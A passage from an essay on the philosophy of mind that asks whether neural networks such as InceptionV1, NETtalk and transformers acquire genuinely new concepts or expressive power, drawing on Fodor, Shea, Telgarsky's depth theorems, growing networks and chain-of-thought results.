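and runs at right angles to the radius, in the direction $t + 90°$. A list of short edges with these positions and directions describes the arc completely, and the weights into InceptionV1's curve detectors roughly follow such a list. The trained detectors tolerate colours and textures that defeat the hand-built ones, so they presumably have several ways to find each piece of a curve. But whatever replaces an edge detector at a given point still has to indicate a piece of contour at that point, running in that direction. The replacement has the same content as the original.

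The curve detector adds up evidence and can respond when some edges are missing, so it resembles a prototype more than a strict definition. Many of its direct inputs are smaller curve detectors, so a definition that doesn't mention curves has to refer to features several layers down. Neither fact makes the detector look like a primitive, since a prototype also gets its content from its parts. High-low frequency detectors are an even clearer case of a feature defined by its parts, because they represent only fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other.

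Dogs are harder to define by their parts. InceptionV1 combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads into a unit that responds to either, but those detectors already represent dogs. In earlier layers, the network has to build a dog's-head detector from detectors for fur, snouts and eyes, and no arrangement of those parts determines what a dog is. A shaved dog is still a dog, while a realistic toy can have fur, a snout and eyes without being one. A person could also recognize dogs by their barking instead of their snouts and still be thinking about dogs.

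Laurence described a sustaining mechanism for DOG that Eric Margolis had proposed. The learner stores a "kind syndrome", a collection of properties that typical dogs show, and also tends to count something as a dog only if it shares the hidden nature of typical dogs. The syndrome brings the learner close to the right category, and the assumption about hidden natures excludes fakes and cats that look like dogs in the dark. InceptionV1 has something like the syndrome, but nothing that would make it reject a perfect fake. Its dog features may therefore represent only a dog-like look, which could well be composed of fur and snouts. But the people who labelled the training photographs meant dogs, so calling a toy a dog is an error by the standard used to train the network. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard is enough to give a feature its content.

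Composition is even less plausible for a representation of a single individual. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* uses the example of learning to recognise a particular man, John. John might grow a beard and lose his hair, and he might have a twin. Any description of his appearance, however detailed, could fit someone else, so features for face shapes and hair colours can only sustain a representation of John, not compose one.

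| Feature | Do earlier features compute it? | Do they compose it? | Do they sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | Yes | Yes, at least roughly | Yes, but only features for pieces of contour will do |
| Dog | Yes | Only if it represents a dog-like look | Yes, and features with other contents could replace them |
| John | Yes | Only if it represents John's look, which a twin could share | Yes, and features with other contents could replace them |

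The Texas feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is similar to the examples of dogs and John. A mention of Dallas activates it, but a person or model could think about Texas without knowing that Dallas exists.

### Fodor's dilemma

Fodor tried to show, without looking inside any particular network, that neural networks offer no new way to acquire concepts. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, say that mental representations are distributed, meaning that a pattern across many units represents something that no single unit does. Fodor asks what the representations are distributed over, and Shea presents Fodor's reasoning as a dilemma.

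If concepts are distributed over neurons, then connectionism is a claim about how brains implement concepts. That claim is of no interest to psychology, because every psychological theory needs some implementation and nobody thinks that each concept has its own neuron. If concepts are distributed over other representations, then each unit stands for a small "microfeature", and the content of a pattern is a weighted combination of these microfeatures. But this is the old programme of building concepts out of simpler ones, which Fodor thinks has already failed.

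At the symposium he used BROWN COW to repeat his complaints that nobody can find the definitions and that prototypes don't combine. He thinks that BROWN and COW combine easily because they have no parts, and that a brown cow is anything that is both brown and a cow.

Connectionists have usually replied that their units combine microfeatures in a better way, or that a network can recruit extra units as it learns. Shea thinks they conceded too much by agreeing that each unit represents something. The units in a model are not neurons, and many of them don't represent anything.

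His simplest illustration is a colour-sorting network by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. Its input is twelve readings of the light reflected from a patch of colour. Each reading is a number from 0 to 255 written in eight binary digits, so the network has 96 input units. A reading of 211, for instance, becomes 11010011. The unit for the last digit is on when the reading is odd and off when it is even. It would be strange to say that this unit represents a microfeature of the colour. Only the eight units together represent a reading, so the representation is distributed over units that represent nothing by themselves.

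### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

To explain where new representations come from, Shea distinguishes representation from correlational information. A state $F$ carries correlational information about a property $G$ if it changes the probability of $G$:

$$P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$$

Shea argues that training can turn units that only carry correlational information into representations. Many things carry such information. Wet pavement carries information about rain, and a hidden unit with random weights carries information about many properties of whatever the network is shown. Representation requires more. For instance, a representation can be wrong, but wet pavement isn't wrong about rain when someone has washed the street.

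His main example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987 to turn English text into codes for phonemes, or speech sounds. A hidden layer processes the letters, and the output units give the phoneme to pronounce. If the hidden layer has $n$ units, its activity for any letter in any word is a list of $n$ numbers, or a point in an $n$-dimensional space.

Before training, the points form no useful groups. Training supplies only the correct phonemes, without labelling them as vowels or consonants. But separating vowels from consonants helps the network choose a phoneme, and by the end of training the points fall into two clusters, one for each category. The later weights use this difference to select the phoneme.

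Shea argues that the clusters are representations according to two theories of what gives a representation its content. One is Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence. Cats on dark nights can make people think DOG, but only because dogs do, so on this theory the thought is about dogs. The vowel cluster responds both to vowels and to a mixed set of letter shapes. Shea argues that its response to the shapes depends on its response to vowels, because the network would never have picked out those shapes if they hadn't indicated vowels.

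This is questionable because it relies on the network's history. If English spelling changed so that the same letters no longer stood for vowels, the trained network would still respond to the letters, which suggests that the dependence is now reversed. Shea concedes in a related case that it's unclear how to assess such hypotheticals.

His argument is stronger when he uses infotel semantics, a theory he developed himself. On this theory, a state represents whatever it had to keep track of for the system's training to succeed. The output units represent phonemes because phonemes were the standard of correctness. The hidden clusters represent vowels and consonants because the network tracks that distinction and uses it to produce the right phonemes. Nothing in the hidden layer had such a role before training, so the representations are new.

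The input units, unlike the hidden ones, represent letters from the start, so Fodor might say that the vowel cluster is composed of letters. Shea replies that letters only sustain it, since nothing in the network defines a vowel as a complicated property of strings of text. The replacement test supports him, because the letter "y" spells a vowel in "happy" and a consonant in "yes", and someone who had never learned to read could sort the same sounds by ear.

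Shea calls a change explicable-by-content if it makes sense as a rational step, given what the earlier representations mean. The learner in the dax experiment takes such a step from SMALL and RED to SMALL OR RED. NETtalk's hidden units can't have changed in this way, because they had no contents to start from. But the network did extract the distinction from thousands of examples in which it mattered, so the change isn't like the effect of a bump on the head. According to Shea, Fodor assumed that any psychological process must be explicable-by-content, and so he classified everything else as innate.

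Shea finds the same pattern in a theory of face recognition by John Morton and Mark Johnson. Half an hour after birth, babies prefer to look at moving patterns with blobs arranged roughly like a face. This bias directs their attention to faces, and a second system then learns the statistical differences between faces. Eventually the baby can recognise a particular person from many angles. The early bias helps the baby learn this ability but plays no part in the ability itself. If experience merely triggered an innate concept of that person, Shea argues, it would be an accident that babies have to see the person to acquire it. Evolution also can't have supplied the details of that person's face.

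Shea also applies the argument to Carey's account of number. He thinks the child's leap from the first few number words to the rest of the list is the step that escapes Fodor's argument, because the contents of her earlier representations don't make it rational. This fits Carey's admission that the leap has no logical warrant. But the child's position differs from NETtalk's because she already understands "one" to "four", and her guess about "five" makes good sense given what those words mean, even though it doesn't follow from them. The content of her earlier representations therefore seems to explain a large part of the leap. Carey would probably want it to, since she needs bootstrapping to count as learning.

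### Features whose parts have meanings

NETtalk suits Shea's argument because its individual hidden units don't seem to represent anything, but in InceptionV1 the parts of a curve detector respond to edges and lines. Shea says his argument doesn't require the parts to be meaningless, because existing representations can cause a new one to develop without defining it.

A feature's history doesn't settle whether its parts compose it, because very different histories can lead to much the same circuit. The person who set the weights of the hand-built curve detectors reasoned from what each unit represents, which is a rational step and entirely explicable-by-content. Gradient descent reached a similar arrangement by following the slope of the error, without using the content of any unit. Shea's account of training shows that features can develop without anything like reasoning. Showing that the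 finished feature isn't a combination of its parts takes a further argument, and the one that works for vowels doesn't work for curves.

If the network's inputs are representations, it had the materials to define a curve before training. The inputs give the brightness of every pixel, edges are contrasts in brightness, and curves are composed of edges. The untrained network's lack of edge detectors would then not be enough to make curves new. Shea could answer that a pixel's unit, like a single binary digit in the colour network, only carries information and doesn't represent anything. This answer seems weak because the digit means nothing without its neighbours, whereas the activation of a pixel's unit rises and falls with the brightness of one spot, and the next layer uses it as a measure of that brightness.

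Shea's view fits the network's polysemantic units better. If patterns are distributed over representations, the unit for cats and cars would have to mean something like CAT FACE OR CAR FRONT OR CAT'S LEG. It's more natural to say that the unit carries information about all three but represents none of them, and that the representations are directions across many such units. The same network can then contain both curve features that Fodor would recognise as combinations and dog features to which his dilemma doesn't apply.

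*Are most of our concepts innate?* (Kaye, 1993) argues that a concept can be semantically primitive at one level of explanation and still be at least partly acquired, which suggests a way to describe the dog features. A psychologist who works with concepts like DOG and SNOUT would find nothing that defines DOG, even though an engineer who traced the weights would find a great deal of machinery behind it.

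### What Rogers and McClelland said, and what Fodor answered

At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Timothy Rogers presented a network that he and James McClelland had trained on simple facts about plants and animals. One group of input units stands for eight things, such as a canary and a pine tree, and another stands for four kinds of question, such as what the thing can do or what it has. Given "canary" and "can", the trained network outputs "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

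The network starts with small random weights, so its hidden layer represents all eight things alike. During training, the plants and animals separate first, then the birds from the fish and the flowers from the trees, and finally the individual species. The broad division comes first because plants and animals differ in many properties that vary together. Once the network represents animals as similar to one another, anything it learns about the canary's ability to move generalizes correctly to the robin and the fish, and much less to the pine tree, which can't move.

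Rogers thought another simulation was more relevant to Fodor. He trained the network on four families of eight things, and no two families shared any inputs or outputs. But the pattern of similarities among members was the same in every family, so each thing had a counterpart in each of the other families. All the families shared a hidden layer, where the network learned to represent counterparts as similar. Rogers concluded that it had learned something that "doesn't reduce to its constituent properties".

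Rogers is right that no shared property defines the new grouping, because its members have none. But the counterparts do share a position within a pattern of similarities, so the grouping could still have a more abstract definition. Someone with the concepts FAMILY, MEMBER and SIMILAR could presumably describe it. The network didn't start with those concepts in any obvious sense, so the grouping is at least new to the network. The psychologist Jesse Snedeker, who led the discussions, thought the model resembled a prototype theory in which weighted features limit the possible concepts. Rogers answered that a prototype is the same in every situation, whereas his network can treat two telephones as alike when the question is how to use them and as different when the question is how they will look in a living room.

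After Rogers spoke, McClelland argued to Fodor that a network doesn't need a representation of dogs before it can learn that dogs bark. It can start with a few hidden units with random weights, and training shapes the representation and its connection to barking together.

Fodor allowed that McClelland might be right, but called the view "pragmatism with a computer". By pragmatism he meant the mistake of equating having a concept with being able to do something, rather than with being able to think with it. For a network, that something is producing the right outputs. Fodor accused psychologists of the same mistake. McClelland said he believed that what a network learns in its hidden layers becomes available to think about. Fodor replied that nothing in the theory supported this belief.

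Fodor's reply does not rebut McClelland's point about learning. It changes the question from whether a network must have a concept before learning about it to whether it ever has a concept at all. That is a fair question, and in 2005 McClelland had little evidence with which to answer it. Swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku provides slightly more, because the model used the feature as an interchangeable part of a longer computation. But this does not come close to showing that the model can put TEXAS into any thought where CALIFORNIA would fit.

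Fodor also complained that connectionists ignore logical form, which a hypothesis must have before evidence can confirm it. If he is right, training a network isn't hypothesis testing, so an argument about the limits of hypothesis testing doesn't apply to it. He would then have to say that training isn't learning.

Fodor said much the same to Laurence. If people were built so that mastering hydrodynamics caused them to acquire the concept DOG, he said, they would have learned hydrodynamics but not DOG. A sustaining mechanism can even rest on a false theory. The ancient Greeks who believed that stars were holes in the curtain of heaven could still think about stars. Fodor doubted that anyone could say what would make an experience evidence for a concept.

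Laurence replied that how dogs look, unlike hydrodynamics, is relevant to the concept DOG. He then offered to give up the word "learning" if Fodor agreed that such concepts are neither innate nor acquired by anything like a kick in the head. This seems right, since the dispute had become largely verbal. Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, keeps the word but broadens it. He defines learning as a lasting change in a creature's cognitive systems that happens through a psychological process, responds appropriately to the environment, and improves the creature's performance or gives it a new ability. Training InceptionV1 meets all of these conditions except perhaps the need for a psychological process. Whether it meets that one depends on whether anything that happens in an image classifier is psychological.

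### Networks as evidence for empiricism

Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, uses deep networks to argue about how much of the mind is innate. He thinks they support a moderate empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. David Hume held that simple ideas first arise as copies of sense impressions. Buckner proposes instead that they arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations" of those impressions, meaning operations that work on many kinds of input, not just, say, faces or animals.

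Convolution, one of Buckner's examples, uses the same weights at every position, which builds in the assumption that a thing remains the same thing when it moves. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued that this assumption is innate knowledge and supports nativism. Buckner disagrees because the assumption is useful for any data with the right mathematical pattern, including data that have nothing to do with space. He is less comfortable with designing a network's layers to suit Go before the network has played a game.

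Buckner puts Fodor's nativism aside. In a footnote he suggests that Fodor was "probably trolling everyone" to some extent, and meant only that the mind must start with blank symbols, which experience can trigger and then attach information to. That thesis is weaker than the one Fodor argued for in 1975, which Buckner's principle doesn't answer. A transformation in Buckner's sense is a kind of computation. A long series of transformations turns pixels into a curve detector, and a similar series could produce a feature for John, but only the curve detector is composed of simpler features. Buckner could therefore be right about how little a network needs at the start without showing that it gains any new primitives.

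Weiskopf (2025), in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, criticises a later part of Buckner's book, where Buckner uses neural networks to defend Hume's account of imagination against two of Fodor's objections. One is that Hume can't explain how a history of hearing bells before meals makes the thought of a bell lead to the thought of food. Buckner responds by appealing to networks that generate pictures from an abstract representation of a category. Weiskopf objects that such a network explains how someone might picture a bell, but not how the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food. This criticism seems fair, and it doesn't depend on how good the pictures are.

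The other objection is that Hume can't explain how people combine concepts systematically. Weiskopf bases this objection on test results. A red cube and a blue sphere involve the same four features as a blue cube and a red sphere, so a system that only registers which features are present will confuse the two pairs. Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP, a network from 2021 that links pictures with text. It was right more than 92% of the time about single objects such as a red cube, but only about 31% of the time about new combinations of two coloured objects. On new examples of relations such as "cube behind cylinder", it scored zero. In a study by Conwell and Ullman, people judged that only 22% of the pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2 matched descriptions of how two things were related.

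These results show that CLIP could represent red and cubes without reliably keeping track of which thing was red, so its features fell short of what Fodor requires of concepts. They don't show that networks in general have this limit. Weiskopf discusses only systems from 2024 or earlier, and he notes some hints that different training data bring CLIP-like systems closer to human performance. He replies that a network trained on carefully chosen data may no longer resemble a person who learns from ordinary experience. That is a reasonable objection to a model of human imagination, but it doesn't bear on whether a network can have features that combine as concepts do.

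In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) reject both Buckner's kind of empiricism and Fodor's claim that nobody can learn a new concept. They argue that many concepts are either innate or come from learning mechanisms specialised for particular subjects, and they treat neural networks, from connectionism to deep learning, as one of the empiricist alternatives to this view. Their view is compatible with their argument against Fodor in the last part of the book because a specialised mechanism can still produce a concept that the learner didn't have before. For example, a baby's innate preference for face-like patterns helps it form a representation of John, although nothing in that preference describes him.

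## Whether training can raise a network's expressive power

Training may not have let InceptionV1 express anything it couldn't express before, even if features for fur and snouts don't define its dog features. Whether a feature is primitive depends on its relation to the features below it, while expressive power depends on everything the network could compute, which the architecture determines before training starts.

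### What training leaves fixed

Gradient descent cannadd a function to a network's function class, the set of functions the network can compute under some setting of its weights. Enlarging the class requires adding units or layers, or changing the function that each unit computes.

The philosopher Andy Clark thought that learning nevertheless transforms what many networks can represent. He argued that a network such as NETtalk, unlike Fodor's learner, has no initial vocabulary to limit what it can learn, because its random starting weights don't represent anything. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, agrees that random weights aren't a vocabulary, but objects that Clark never explains which parts of a trained network represent things, when they begin to do so, or how they could misrepresent anything. Shea's account of NETtalk answers some of these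 questions, but Clark's larger claim still fails, because a network's architecture limits what it can represent whether or not its initial weights represent anything.

A well-known theorem may seem to make this limit unimportant. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. For every continuous function $f$ of $d$ inputs and every margin of error $\varepsilon > 0$, there is some number of hidden units $N$, and some setting of the weights, such that

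$$\Big|\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\Big|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x\in[0,1]^d$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that each hidden unit runs. This is the universal approximation theorem. It allows $N$ to depend on both $f$ and $\varepsilon$, so one has to choose the function and the accuracy before choosing the size of the network. The theorem is therefore about infinitely many function classes taken together, one for each $N$. It doesn't imply that any single network can approximate everything, or that training would find the right weights.

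Rectified units, which compute $\max(0,z)$, show how a network's fixed size limits what it can compute. With a single input $x$, each unit's graph is a flat line that bends once into a slope. A hidden layer of $N$ units adds up $N$ of these graphs, which gives at most $N$ bends and $N+1$ straight pieces. Training can move the bends, but it can't raise that maximum.

### What depth adds

Extra layers are a much cheaper way to get more bends. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, shows this with a function that stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it in half. Its graph looks like a tent, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. For $x$ between 0 and 1, two rectified units are enough to compute it:

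$$T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max\big(0,x-\tfrac12\big)$$

Now suppose that a second layer applies the same function to the result. An input of 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.8, and a third layer would turn it into 0.4. As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and as $x$ goes from ½ to 1, $T(x)$ covers the range again in reverse. The second layer therefore draws a complete tent on each half of the line. Every further layer doubles the number of straight pieces in the same way, so ten layers give

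$$\underbrace{T(T(\cdots T(x)\cdots))}_{10\text{ times}}\quad\text{with}\quad 2^{10}=1{,}024\text{ linear pieces}$$

Each fold needs only one layer, because the next layer's incoming weights can include the multiplications by 2 and −4. A final output unit adds up the last pair. A network with one hidden layer would need a separate unit for each of the 1,023 bends.

| Layers of two rectified units | Hidden units in total | Linear pieces | Units needed in a single hidden layer |
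|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | at least 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |

A smaller shallow network can't closely match the ten-layer network. Suppose 1,024 evenly spaced points, $0, \tfrac{1}{1024}, \tfrac{2}{1024}$ and so on, are labeled 0 and 1 alternately. The ten-layer network gets every label right. A single hidden layer of 127 units has a graph with at most 128 straight pieces, and by Telgarsky's count its answers form at most 256 runs of 0s or 1s. Most of the points must therefore fall in runs of at least three. Because the labels alternate, the network gets at least a third of the points in any such run wrong, for a total of at least 171 mistakes.

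The general result is in Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). For every whole number $k\ge 1$, there is a function that a network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units computes exactly, but that every network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ rectified units gets wrong by at least 1/64 on average. With $k=20$, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units still can't match it. The proof counts how often a function can cross the value ½ along a line. For a network with $l$ layers and $m$ rectified units in total, the line divides into at most

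$$2\left(\frac{2m}{l}\right)^{l}$$

stretches on which the function stays on one side of ½. Extra units increase the base of this expression, whereas extra layers also increase the exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version that needs less depth. For large enough $L$, a network with roughly $L^2$ layers and $L^2$ units can compute a function that no network with $L$ layers and $2^L$ units approximates to within 1/32. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares these theorems to older ones about logic circuits, where shallow circuits also have to be exponentially larger to do the work of certain deep ones.

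The theorems concern functions that mathematicians designed to be hard for shallow networks, such as the zigzag with 1,024 pieces, which no vision system needs. They don't prove that recognising dogs takes many layers. A deep network can also still compute only the functions that some setting of its adjustable numbers produces. The ten-layer network has about 60 of these numbers. Another of Telgarsky's theorems implies that, if the network were given a million points with random labels, almost certainly every setting would get at least a quarter of the labels wrong.

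Depth lets a network of limited size reuse what it has computed. The ten-layer network computes a fold once and all the later layers build on it, whereas the shallow network has to make every bend separately. InceptionV1 similarly detects a piece of curve once and uses the result for circles, spirals and other shapes. This reuse increases practical expressive power, meaning what a system can express within its actual limits. But the gain came from the person who stacked the layers, because all ten were in place before training and the zigzag was already in the network's function class.

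### Networks that add units

In the 1990s, several researchers concluded that a network could escape Fodor's argument only by growing during learning. Steven Quartz argued in 1993 that networks with a fixed structure have "built into their architecture a highly restricted hypothesis space". The psychologist Thomas Shultz quotes this approvingly in the chapter *Developmental Transitions*. Shultz holds that a static network, one that never adds units, can learn new representations but only within the limits of its initial structure.

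Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, proposed that brains avoid this limit by growing new structure in response to experience. They opposed selectionism, the view that the young brain produces far more connections than it needs and experience only removes some of them. Selectionism would fit Fodor's position, since it makes development a choice among existing options. They cite a study of macaque monkeys in which connection density in the prefrontal cortex peaked at about two months and didn't start to fall until puberty, so pruning can't explain the cognitive development in between. This is good evidence against pruning as the main mechanism, although we can't tell from a count of connections which functions a brain can compute.

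Shultz's models of child development use cascade-correlation, which starts with a network of only input and output units. The algorithm trains the weights between them until the error stops falling. It then trains candidate hidden units so that their activity follows the remaining error as closely as possible, adds the best one to the network, and freezes that unit's incoming weights. Finally, it retrains the output weights and repeats the process if the error is still too high.

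Sirois and Shultz (1999), in *Learning, Development, and Nativism*, illustrate this with the "exclusive or" rule, by which a card is a dax if it is small or red but not both. This is one of the two card rules that a single unit can't compute, and training leaves the unit's weights close to zero because nothing else reduces the error. Suppose the program then adds a hidden unit $h$ that fires only for small red cards, and the output unit fires when $s+r-2h-0.5$ is above zero:

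| Card | $s$ (small) | $r$ (red) | $h$ (small and red) | $s+r-2h-0.5$ | Dax? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| Small blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Large red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Small red | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | no |

With the extra unit, the network can compute all sixteen rules for sorting the cards, up from fourteen. A static network that started with a suitable hidden unit would reach the same answers, but its function class would have contained the rule before training.

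One could object that a static network with very small weights resembles a network that hasn't grown yet, since training gradually brings the static network's idle units into use. Shultz replies that even idle units pass on some activation and affect how training adjusts the other weights, whereas a unit that hasn't joined a growing network does neither. He also argues that starting with a huge network is no solution, because it will memorise its examples instead of generalising. Very large networks now often generalise well, which weakens this second argument, but the argument concerns what a network can learn from data rather than what it can express.

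In *Can connectionism save constructivism?*, Marcus (1998) denied that neural networks supported the view that children construct new kinds of representation. He argued that the models in *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book by Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, depend on representations built in from the start. In his simulations, the models couldn't derive abstract representations that weren't already built in. Shultz partly agrees. He thinks that Elman and his colleagues reintroduced a mild form of innateness by using static networks, because whoever chooses the right structure for a problem has supplied part of the solution. He takes this as a reason to use growing networks rather than to give up on constructivism.

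The two also disagreed about an experiment with infants. Marcus and colleagues played babies three-word sentences with a pattern, such as "li ga li", and found that the babies later paid more attention to new words in a different pattern than to new words in the familiar one. They concluded that babies learn abstract rules and that standard networks couldn't. Shultz lists nine network models that reproduce the basic result, including a growing network of his own. In his simulations, about 7% of the networks showed the reverse preference, compared with about 6% of the babies. But his model represents each word with numbers that measure how vowel-like its sounds are, which gives new words a built-in similarity to old ones. The simulations are therefore better evidence that networks can fit the data than that they can do so without presupposing too much.

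### Whether growth is learning

A growing network does gain functions, but it may not gain them by learning. Sirois and Shultz define learning as change within an existing structure, and development as change to the structure itself. By these definitions, Fodor was right that learning can't raise expressive power, because the increase comes from development. He had already allowed that a child's thought might become more powerful as its brain matured.

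Cascade-correlation differs from ordinary maturation because errors on the training examples cause the network to grow, and the new unit's weights depend on those errors. By Carey's test this is learning, because the examples provide relevant evidence for what the unit comes to detect. Shultz likewise notes that each new unit needs training both before and after it joins the network.

But the decision to add a unit depends only on whether the error has stopped falling, and the function class would grow just as much if a timer added units instead. The content of the examples barely affects this growth. It does determine what the new unit detects, but this is a choice among the functions that the larger network can compute, which is the kind of selection Fodor described. I think this makes growing networks a weaker reply to Fodor than their defenders supposed, though they are still a good model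 of how a learner might get the structure it needs.

Fodor could also count the growth rule as part of what the learner starts with. The program for adding units never changes, and it determines in advance which networks could result from which examples. Rule and Piantadosi point out that Alan Turing discussed the same puzzle in 1950. A machine's rules must specify how it will respond to anything that happens to it, so it may seem that the rules can't change and the machine can't learn. Turing answered that learning changes more limited rules, which hold only for a time. If we describe a growing network this way, its basic rules already let it reach networks of every size, so training may not add any continuous function to those it can express.

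### A mind with nothing left to gain

Rule and Piantadosi think that people are already in this position. Their argument starts with the Turing machine, which Turing designed in 1936 as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. The machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed list of rules. Some Turing machines can imitate all the others, and any system with this ability is Turing-universal. If Turing machines can carry out every possible computation, as most computer scientists believe, then no new primitive can increase what a Turing-universal system can express.

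Very simple systems can be universal. Rule 110, for example, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for updating each square according to its own colour and its neighbours'. Propositional logic isn't universal, which is why the child in Fodor's 1975 example would gain expressive power from ALL and SOME.

Rule and Piantadosi conclude that human minds are Turing-universal because people can learn universal systems, program in them and reason about what they will do. If the mind is a computation, each concept is part of that computation, so a universal mind with unlimited memory and time could express every possible concept. It then makes no sense to ask how such a mind could increase its expressive power. On this argument, Fodor's claim that learning can't increase expressive power is true but loses most of its interest, because it would be true of any universal system,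 however little the system knew at the start.

Their conclusion about concepts is less secure than the mathematics. A person could work through every step of a carburettor-recognition program on paper without ever thinking about carburettors, so carrying out the computation wouldn't by itself give them the concept CARBURETOR. On Fodor's own theory, what a concept represents also depends on its causal relation to things in the world. Two people might run the same computation but think about different animals because their surroundings contain different ones. If that is right, being able to express every computation isn't the same as being able to express every content.

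### The mind that holds five symbols

Real minds don't have unlimited memory and time, and Rule and Piantadosi think that these limits are what make genuine concept learning possible. They imagine a mind that can combine no more than five symbols at once. It has a universal set of primitives, but it can't express a concept that takes six of them, say

$$A\;B\;C\;D\;E\;F$$

But it can combine three primitives and name the result. Suppose it forms two such chunks, $P = A\,B\,C$ and $Q = D\,E\,F$. The concept is now $P\,Q$, which uses only two symbols, so it falls inside the mind's hypothesis space, where it didn't before. Chunks can also contain other chunks. If every chunk combines five symbols, a thought made of five chunks can cover 25 primitives, and one more level brings this to 125. As in the zigzag network, each new level multiplies what the levels below it can do.

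The same method would help a child who tried to build SEVEN from SINGLETON and REMOVE ONE. Applying REMOVE ONE six times and then SINGLETON takes seven symbols, which is too many. If the child names three removals REMOVE THREE, she can apply REMOVE THREE twice and then SINGLETON, which takes only three symbols.

Fodor accepted something close to this when discussing the benefits of learning a natural language. But he considered limits of memory theoretically uninteresting, and framed his argument around minds without them. Rule and Piantadosi reply that his argument then applies to minds nobody has. They seem right if the question is how people come to think new thoughts. A learner can also choose chunks rationally, by naming the combinations that best explain its experience. Rule and Piantadosi cite computer models that do this with Bayesian inference. But $P$, like LIFT, only abbreviates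 a combination of older symbols, so chunking raises practical expressive power without adding a new primitive.

Their account also replaces the idea that a mind either possesses a concept or doesn't with a matter of degree. They compare several word processors. All of them have a keyboard, so all can produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With only the keyboard, the typist has to supply nearly all of it. If another program has an unlabelled button for each of the book's nineteen chapters, the typist needs to supply only the order of the chapters, which is about 57 bits. With a button for each sentence, it is about 36,000 bits. For a concept $c$, they define

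$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

where $T(c)$ is the total information needed to specify the concept and $R(c)$ is how much of it the learner still has to get from outside.

This describes an untrained network better than Rey's notion of possession does. InceptionV1's function class included a network with curve detectors from the start, just as the plain keyboard could produce *The Hobbit*. But the random initial weights contained almost none of the information needed to pick out that network. The architecture supplied some of it, for example by using the same weights at every position, and training on photographs supplied much of the rest. Nobody has measured these amounts for a curve detector, so for now the formula is mainly useful for stating the question.

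### Whether a feature is a chunk

A curve detector resembles a chunk in that it reduces many edges in a certain arrangement to a single number, which later units can use without reconstructing the arrangement. Naming a chunk also lets the five-symbol mind express something that was previously beyond its limits. By contrast, training produces a curve detector from a unit that was already there, and the class of functions that a network of that width and depth can compute stays the same. So training doesn't raise even the practical expressive power of the network as a whole. The hidden unit that cascade-correlation adds is more like a chunk, because the network couldn't compute "small or red but not both" until it had that unit.

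Training can still increase what one part of a network can do. Suppose a static network already has the hidden unit $h$, but with random weights that keep it always off. The output unit can then compute fourteen of the sixteen rules if only its own weights change. Once training has made $h$ respond to small red cards, the output unit can compute all sixteen. It has gained two rules, although the network as a whole has gained none. Clark's claim that learning transforms what a network can represent seems to be true in this sense. In InceptionV1, a later layer that receives curves can produce a circle detector in one step, which it couldn't do if it received only pixels.

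Chunks also differ from features in that the mind that named $P$ can replace it with $A\,B\,C$ whenever it needs to. A curve detector's activation doesn't show which edges were present, because an imperfect curve and a faint one can produce the same number. And if a dog feature represents dogs rather than a dog-like look, it isn't an abbreviation for any combination of fur and snouts. A feature can therefore save later layers as much work as a chunk would without being defined by its parts.

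### Written intermediate steps

Language models such as Claude can get around their fixed depth by writing down intermediate results. They use an architecture called the transformer, which has a set number of layers and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through all the layers for each token. If the model has to answer immediately, the number of layers limits the length of its longest chain of computation. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model read it on the next pass and put it through the same layers again.

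The zigzag shows why this helps. Telgarsky proves that a small network that repeatedly receives its own output can compute the same function as a much deeper one. A single fold needs only two rectified units and an output unit, and applying it ten times produces all 1,024 linear pieces with the same few weights. Something has to store the result precisely between passes. For the 1,024 evenly spaced points, ten binary digits are enough.

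William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). Earlier work had shown, assuming a standard conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits, that a transformer that answers immediately can't solve certain simple problems when the input is long enough. One is to follow a machine that changes from one state to another with each symbol it reads. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the number of written steps makes a large difference:

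| Written steps allowed | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Can't follow every such machine, if the conjecture holds |
| Proportional to the logarithm of the input's length | Only slightly more |
| Proportional to the input's length | Can follow any machine with a fixed number of states |
| Any polynomial in the input's length | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

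The last two results assume small changes to how a standard transformer rescales its activations. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They proved that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any logic circuit with $T$ gates in $T$ written steps, provided the transformer's width grows slowly with input length.

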